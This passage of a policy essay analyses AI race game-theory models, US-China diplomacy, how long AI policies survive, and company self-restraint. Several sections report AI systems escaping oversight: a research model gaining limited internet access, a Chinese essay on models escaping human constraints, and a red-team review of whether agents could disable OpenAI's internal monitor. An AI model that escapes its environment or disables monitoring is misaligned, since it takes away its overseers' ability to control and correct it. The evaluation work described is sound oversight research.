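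The regulators sometimes prevailed. In 1964 the AEC's staff judged that a site at Bodega Bay, close to California's San Andreas Fault, was unsuitable, and the electricity company dropped its plan. No accident at a power reactor the AEC had licensed is known to have killed a member of the public, but the agency's double role repeatedly led it to withhold evidence that outsiders needed to judge the risk.

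In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its development work to another agency. The change was incomplete at first, since many of the same people stayed on. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

Congress could move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, which promotes exports, or at least end the unit's duty to resist foreign regulation. Either change would cost little and make CAISI's findings easier to trust. But the president and Congress would still set the policy it works under, and reorganising it would not stop them from wanting to beat a rival country.

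### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how such a rivalry affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

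A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

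*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both make each team less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
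|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team takes more risk when it knows it is weak, or when it leads and can see a rival close behind. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Both results have exceptions. When enmity and *µ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, adding rivals slightly reduces the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

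### Two states that would both rather stop

Armstrong and colleagues did not let their teams agree to stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, asked whether two states could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if it became confident enough in Chinese restraint to lower the second figure below 10 percent, it would do better to hold back.

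The table below shows the same problem for two states, A and B, with invented payoffs. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

In what game theorists call a trust dilemma, each state likes mutual restraint best, but restraint while the other races is its worst outcome. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 8, mutual racing 4, and restraint alone 0. If state A thinks the chance that state B will restrain itself is *p*, A expects 10*p* from restraint and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will restrain itself will therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

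If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too, both states get 4, instead of 8 for the cheat and 0 for the other. If the probability of this is *d*, the confidence that A needs falls to two-thirds of (1 − *d*), or about 7 percent when inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. Verification reduces both the gain from cheating and the harm from being cheated, so neither state has to trust the other very much.

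Some people think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would most like to race alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this conclusion by assuming that a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety then always makes a state less secure if its rival continues. In the table above, raising the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 12 would also make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and without inspections no amount of trust would be enough. But with inspectors who catch nine cheats in ten, A again needs about 7 percent confidence. Good verification may therefore matter more than which of the two games the states are playing.

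Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections open enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the largest training runs need very large data centres that states could keep apart from military computers. They acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many small sites. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI.

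An agreement may also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading state and one that is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, partly because it can no longer copy new advances from the leader. But if both states keep adding chips during the pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months by the end of the second year. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret effort takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

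These figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a long pause should limit new chips as well as training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years, longer than any of these limits.

Some steps that build trust could also speed up a race. Barnett suggests that the United States and China share the locations of their large data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do. Knowing the locations helps each side check that the other is showing restraint. Capability updates might reveal that the rival is close, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes the leader less careful. It would probably be safer to share locations first and capabilities only once both sides had agreed on limits.

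### Objections to the race models

All of these models assume that leaders believe they are in a race with a finish line. Katzke and Futerman noted in 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which is different from a project to build superintelligence first. If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, a country may lose little by coming second. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he does see a race, though he didn't say what would count as winning.

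The models may also overstate how much safety holds a team back. A commenter on the LessWrong page *ai arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. An army has little use for an agent that deletes its own files. If each precaution recovers half of the performance it takes away, a team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. When no team knows anyone's capability, the safety level then doubles, and the table's chance of disaster for five teams falls from 70 to 40 percent. The objection applies best to everyday reliability. A six-month delay to study a danger that may never appear improves the product much less.

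A third objection is that rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the bitterest rivals consider a disaster no worse than losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows even such rivals to consider a catastrophe far worse than losing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If they fear it less, the outcome can be a trust dilemma or a race, and a race is most likely when the two are nearly level. In some cases the leader pauses but the follower does not, because it sees a chance to overtake.

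The results of these models depend on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls as signs that concern is rising. But a president who calls the danger a hoax will act as if it were close to zero, and a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe can't restrain a leader who doesn't believe in the danger. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) is also pessimistic, rating AI as less favourable for coordination than successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions.

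### What American officials say about China

American officials often argue that regulation would let China win the AI race. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's main AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead by regulating too much, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but called losing the lead a national security threat. Two days later he said that the country could not impose a moratorium without losing its edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

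The race model gives this argument some support. A leader with a larger lead can be more careful, and Trump has said that winning would help to address the risks. But a lead reduces the danger only if the leader gives up some of it for safety. On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that it was "leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). A country that far ahead could delay briefly for testing with less risk of being overtaken than one whose rival was close behind.

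Trump has also rejected international control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations on 22 September (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). Yet that same week he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

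The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), although the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These agreements suggest that the rivals can cooperate on AI. But a promise about military decisions does not limit how capable a model either country may train, and nobody has announced the inspections that would change the choice in the payoff table.

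Other democracies have also moved away from restraint. Kraus found that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, did not use the word "safety" in its June 2025 statement on AI. In 2023 the group had written a voluntary code asking developers to test for dangers such as self-replicating models. Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to competition between states, lobbying and AI's growing commercial success.

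France shows that American pressure is only part of the explanation. It had proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation so that European companies could compete. By then it had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O was lobbying for lighter rules. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the state's ambition and the company's lobbying each contributed to the change.

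### China's position

Chinese officials have recently emphasized the dangers of AI more. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules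 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

This weakens the claim that China would never accept restraint, but it doesn't show that China would stop if the United States did. A country that is behind gains from slowing the leader whether or not it fears a catastrophe, so Xi's appeal fits both a sincere wish for safety and a plan to catch up. China's government also promotes its own AI industry, and the agency that announced the safety standards is responsible for economic growth. Binding limits on Chinese developers, or an offer to admit foreign inspectors, would be better evidence because China would have to give something up.

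The Chinese experts whom Qi quoted were also suspicious, and saw Amodei's call for a slowdown as part of an effort to contain China and preserve American dominance. Each side can therefore dismiss the other's proposals for restraint as a trick, which lowers *p* in the payoff table even if both proposals are sincere.

### The UN appeal and the Paris Call

Other governments have tried to draw the two rivals into a wider agreement. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should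 agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres can propose a framework but can't make states join it. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, and Trump had already rejected international control. A year is also very little time to negotiate a treaty, unless the treaty requires as little of states as the Chernobyl conventions did.

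A smaller group acted first. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

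Shared alerts could still be useful, given how late Australia learned of the Medicare breach, and OpenAI has now promised to share them. But the two states whose rivalry drives the race have not signed the agreement, and neither has Google, one of the three companies with the strongest public models. The U.S. government could still press the American companies that did sign to move faster.

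## Whether policy survives a change of government

A leader who agrees to restrain AI may leave office long before the danger arrives, so the policy has to last. It survives formally if its text remains in force, and in practice if officials keep carrying it out and have the staff and money to do so.

A policy's legal text and its practical effects don't always survive together. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but two days before that date the Commerce Department under President Trump told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it. The rule remained on the books, but nobody had to obey it. In 2015, President Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked that order in 2017,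 but its effects lasted because the police had already returned the equipment. The Defense Department scrapped most of it, and some of the vehicles in Michigan became targets on a National Guard range.

### How easily a successor can undo a policy

The table lists five instruments, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest, under American procedure.

| Instrument | How to undo it | Example for AI |
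|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | A signatory stops honouring it | The White House safety accord of September 2026 |
| Executive order | The president signs another order | The June 2026 order on early access to models |
| Agency rule | The agency usually has to propose a new rule, take comments and give reasons that satisfy a court | The chip export rule of January 2025 |
| Statute | Congress passes a repeal and the president signs it, or a court strikes the law down | No federal law on frontier models yet |
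| Treaty | The government gives notice and waits | No treaty on frontier models yet |

A treaty can be easier to undo than a law. In 2017 Trump failed to get a Republican Congress to repeal Obama's health law, but in 2020 he withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over member countries, without a vote in Congress. Rules that an agency finishes shortly before an election are also vulnerable, because Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority if the president agrees. It did so more than a dozen times in 2017.

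### What research on repeal has found

Executive orders last longer than people assume. According to the study *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, and some orders fall into more than one of these groups. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* counts only reversals by later presidents and finds 508 among the 4,244 orders issued since Harry Truman took office, or about 12 percent. Only 5 percent of those reversals came in a president's first 30 days. But both counts include many routine orders that no successor had a reason to change, so they probably understate the risk to contested orders.

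Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examined what shortens the life of an executive order, using orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. An order's lifespan depended on its fixed features and on later changes in the political climate. Orders that presidents issued while in conflict with Congress lasted longer. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to higher quality and wider agreement. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or high public disapproval, especially if the change would be large.

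Programmes that Congress creates are not permanent either. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. It found that changes in partisan make-up since the Congress that created a programme strongly affected whether the programme survived and how large it was. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, summarising the figures in an interview with the Niskanen Center, said that in each of its first ten years a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1 percent chance of ending outright. Over the decade, the chance of ending or changing substantially comes to between 34 and 40 percent. Programmes that lasted a decade were much more likely to continue unchanged. Patashnik also cited work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress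 is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than one that half of each party supported.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms in fields such as taxes, farm subsidies and air travel. Those that lasted gave organised groups a stake in them, led companies to make investments that were hard to reverse, and weakened the institutions that opponents relied on. Airline deregulation did all three. New airlines entered the market, older ones reorganised their routes, and Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which would have had to administer any return to regulation. By contrast, a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, charged premiums immediately for benefits that would come later. Older people protested and Congress repealed it, as Business of Government recounts.

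An AI safety law would have much the same weakness as the Medicare reform. Developers would pay for testing up front, but nobody could identify the people it saved. Patashnik considers such concentrated costs and scattered benefits a warning sign that a reform may not last.

Legislators could partly protect a policy by giving some groups a reason to defend it. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would earn their living from the law, so they would probably lobby to keep it. Trump's June 2026 order might also create defenders among the partners who get early access to new models. A power company that came to rely on this access would be worse off if a later president ended it. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential orders and interest groups, supports the idea that an order can last if it strengthens the groups that want it. But those groups will defend whatever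 benefits them, which may not be what reduces the risk most. Verifiers, for example, would have reason to defend yearly audits even if the audits had stopped finding problems.

### The 2023 order and the testing institute

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and Thrower's research would suggest that orders signed under such conditions last longer on average. But the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

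The duty to report ended with the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require regular reports from developers, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. A finalized rule would have been harder to remove, although the department could have stopped enforcing it, as it later did with the chip rule.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, stayed open after the revocation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and called it "pro-innovation, pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A NIST presentation (2025) described the unit as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. The unit also took on the task of guarding against foreign regulation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards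 and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group ARI, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. That was a fair reading for a while, since the unit kept testing models and published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that autumn.

After Trump's September 2026 order to say "super intelligence", the unit was renamed a second time, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A change of vocabulary doesn't alter anyone's legal powers. According to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language unchanged.

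CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, and staff left. In October the administration was planning to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help run the unit six months earlier. These losses were more serious than the changes to the unit's name, and no election caused them. The unit still formally exists after a new president and two new names, but in practice only part of it has survived.

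Britain's institute also has no statute of its own, but it has fared better. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as Kraus notes, but ministers have since promised it more money. Neither country's law protected its institute, so the difference probably comes from what the later governments wanted.

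A government can bring back part of a policy that it ended. About 16 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed the June 2026 order asking developers for early access to their models, which Cameron described as a fundamental shift. Shortly before, Trump had backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety, which was partly inspired by Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. The new order is weaker than Biden's because developers can refuse, but it is evidence that a frightening model can persuade a president to act even when his party has opposed such measures. Since Trump changed course so quickly, he could also reverse the new order.

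### Europe's postponed rules

The EU delayed part of its AI Act, a statute, without a change of government in Brussels. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 elections, which may have made the delay easier to pass.

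The practical argument for waiting was that the technical standards companies needed were late and most member states had missed the deadline for naming a contact office. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time in August, so the postponement has so far done little damage to the part of the law that matters most for catastrophic risk.

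American experience suggests that a postponed rule may never apply. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, included a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the law's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect, and attributes this partly to trade-offs between getting a law enacted and making it last. A late start date is plausibly one such trade-off. It makes a rule easier to pass because nobody has to comply yet, but it gives opponents years to lobby before the rule has helped anyone who might defend it. Repeated delays also put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage and give others a reason to wait.

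### What the new Congress can change

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump's term runs until January 2029. A majority in Congress can't restore Biden's order or stop Trump from dismissing the head of CAISI. Some executive orders rest on powers that Congress granted by statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that Congress can change those orders through legislation. But Trump could veto the bill.

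The new majority will have more influence over information and money. Committees can subpoena CAISSI's unpublished assessments and question the officials who stopped their release, although the White House may resist. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also attach conditions to annual spending bills, such as a deadline for publishing test results, but a long dispute with the president over those bills could cause another shutdown and furlough the testers. Democrats can also decline to pass a federal law overriding state AI rules, which would protect California's SB 53 from Congress but not from lawsuits.

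Writing the testing unit into law is a more realistic aim because both parties have supported it. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the unit's current funding, and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the unit needed.

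A statute would prevent a later commerce secretary from closing the unit. It would not guarantee funding, because Congress authorises spending and provides the money in separate steps. It also would not by itself stop the White House from taking the unit's best people.

Divided government may help existing policies more than new ones. If the pattern in *Between Two Fires* holds, Trump will be somewhat less likely to revoke orders while he faces a hostile Congress, whether those orders support AI safety or weaken it. Fewer AI laws are likely to pass, but any that do will need votes from both parties, which should improve their chances of surviving after 2029.

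### Rules that are hard to correct

Making AI rules hard to repeal would also make mistakes in them hard to correct. Suppose Congress had written the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations into a statute, and the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year. After five years, developers could match the ability of a model at the threshold with a thirty-second of the calculations, about 3 × 10²⁴, and the law would not cover the new model. A fixed threshold can also become too strict if ordinary, harmless products come to use that much computing power.

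Legislators can fix some parts of a law in statute and let regulators adjust others. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, but lets the Commission change that number without new legislation. An American law could similarly write into statute the testing agency, its right to inspect models and its duty to publish, and let the agency set the thresholds. None of the parts in statute would depend on a particular technique. But a hostile official could raise a threshold until it covered no model, even though the statute remained in force.

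An AI law could prevent a new administration from weakening safety standards by allowing regulators only to tighten them. US law already restricts the Department of Energy in this way on efficiency standards for household appliances. But a standard that officials set too strictly in a moment of alarm would then remain until Congress acted. A compromise would let the agency loosen a standard only after publishing its test evidence and waiting, say, six months for objections.

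Another option is to let a law expire unless Congress renews it. Patashnik recommends short terms for programmes that will quickly win strong defenders, and at least a decade for those whose beneficiaries are scattered. By this reasoning, an AI testing agency should be permanent, even if its technical standards need yearly review.

Entrenchment also protects weak laws. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and its requirements for developers turned out to be too low, the obstacles to repealing the law would also make it hard to raise those requirements.

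## Measures meant to work without reliable government

Some measures could reduce the risk from AI even if no legislature passes a good law or keeps one in force. For example, a developer can hold back a dangerous model, and a hospital can learn to run without its computers. Most of these measures still need something from the state, though usually less than a licensing scheme or a shutdown order does.

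### Company self-restraint

A developer can stop its own model faster than an agency could, because it needs no legal power and doesn't have to prove anything to a court. OpenAI did this twice in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports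 that the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during that pause because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems.

OpenAI has since started to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, explain which barriers prevent it, and give the results of attempts to break through them. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of a general assurance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

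OpenAI also built a system that can halt a model. The company's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, so a halt should take about an hour. The company took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, which is much longer, but the hour starts only when the monitors notice something.

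The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will accept expense and delay that no law requires. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and both came after a model had got out. They may not have been purely voluntary, since the European Commission gained its powers in August and California was investigating by the end of September.

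Commercial pressure limits how far one company will go. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

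Altman has also suggested a coordinated plan among rival companies, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify the first threshold (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

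A pact would need help from the government, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. The government could exempt them or assure them that it won't sue. It would also have to deal with any developer that refused to join and took the others' customers. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules and promises to support state laws until Congress passes them. Safety cases also need an outside reader, but OpenAI judges its own. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator that could reject them.

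### Outside evaluators

An independent evaluator can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to look for. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says the two evaluators had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report to OpenAI mainly covered how much of the agents' work the system monitored and whether an agent could disable it.

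In three weeks, two outside reviewers found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, even though the company had a strong reason to find them first. OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). By mid-August OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Some of these changes were under way before the review finished, so they can't all be attributed to it.

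OpenAI chose to allow this review, which no American law required, and the full report remains internal. METR had planned to spend two days on the company's premises for a separate investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice because the data had limitations. That was generous, but another company could have refused, or invited only evaluators it expected to be lenient. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to hire an outside auditor. Evaluators of AI systems need a similar law to examine the developers least willing to let them in.

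### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 convinced American electricity companies that another accident at any nuclear plant could close every plant. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote a history of their response, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

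About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, grades the plant from 1 to 5, and reports to the owner's chief executive. At an annual conference, chief executives also hear how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise the owner's insurance premiums, because a mutual insurer that the electricity companies own considers INPO's grades when setting them. The insurer also requires the companies to belong to INPO.

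Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

INPO's worst failure shows how much its peer pressure depended on the regulator. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO told the board of Philadelphia Electric that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left.

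AI developers share some of the electricity companies' fear, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But in the 1980s most electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by teaching each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival company might learn valuable secrets. Independent inspectors could avoid that problem, but they would exert less of the peer pressure that made INPO's grades effective. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers share safety information but doesn't grade them.

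### Liability and insurance

Private lawsuits let victims punish a developer without waiting for a regulator. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit was probably only one cause of the new restriction.

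Lawsuits work less well against catastrophes because courts must still function afterwards, victims must prove what caused the harm, and a developer can't pay out more than it is worth. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial solution. When a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

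Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $20 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. To make the developer pay for that risk when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $1 billion in damages, because the accident has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. A large developer could pay that, but a jury would have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk, and the added damages would be 50 times the harm done. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so Weil's idea probably needs new legislation to take full effect.

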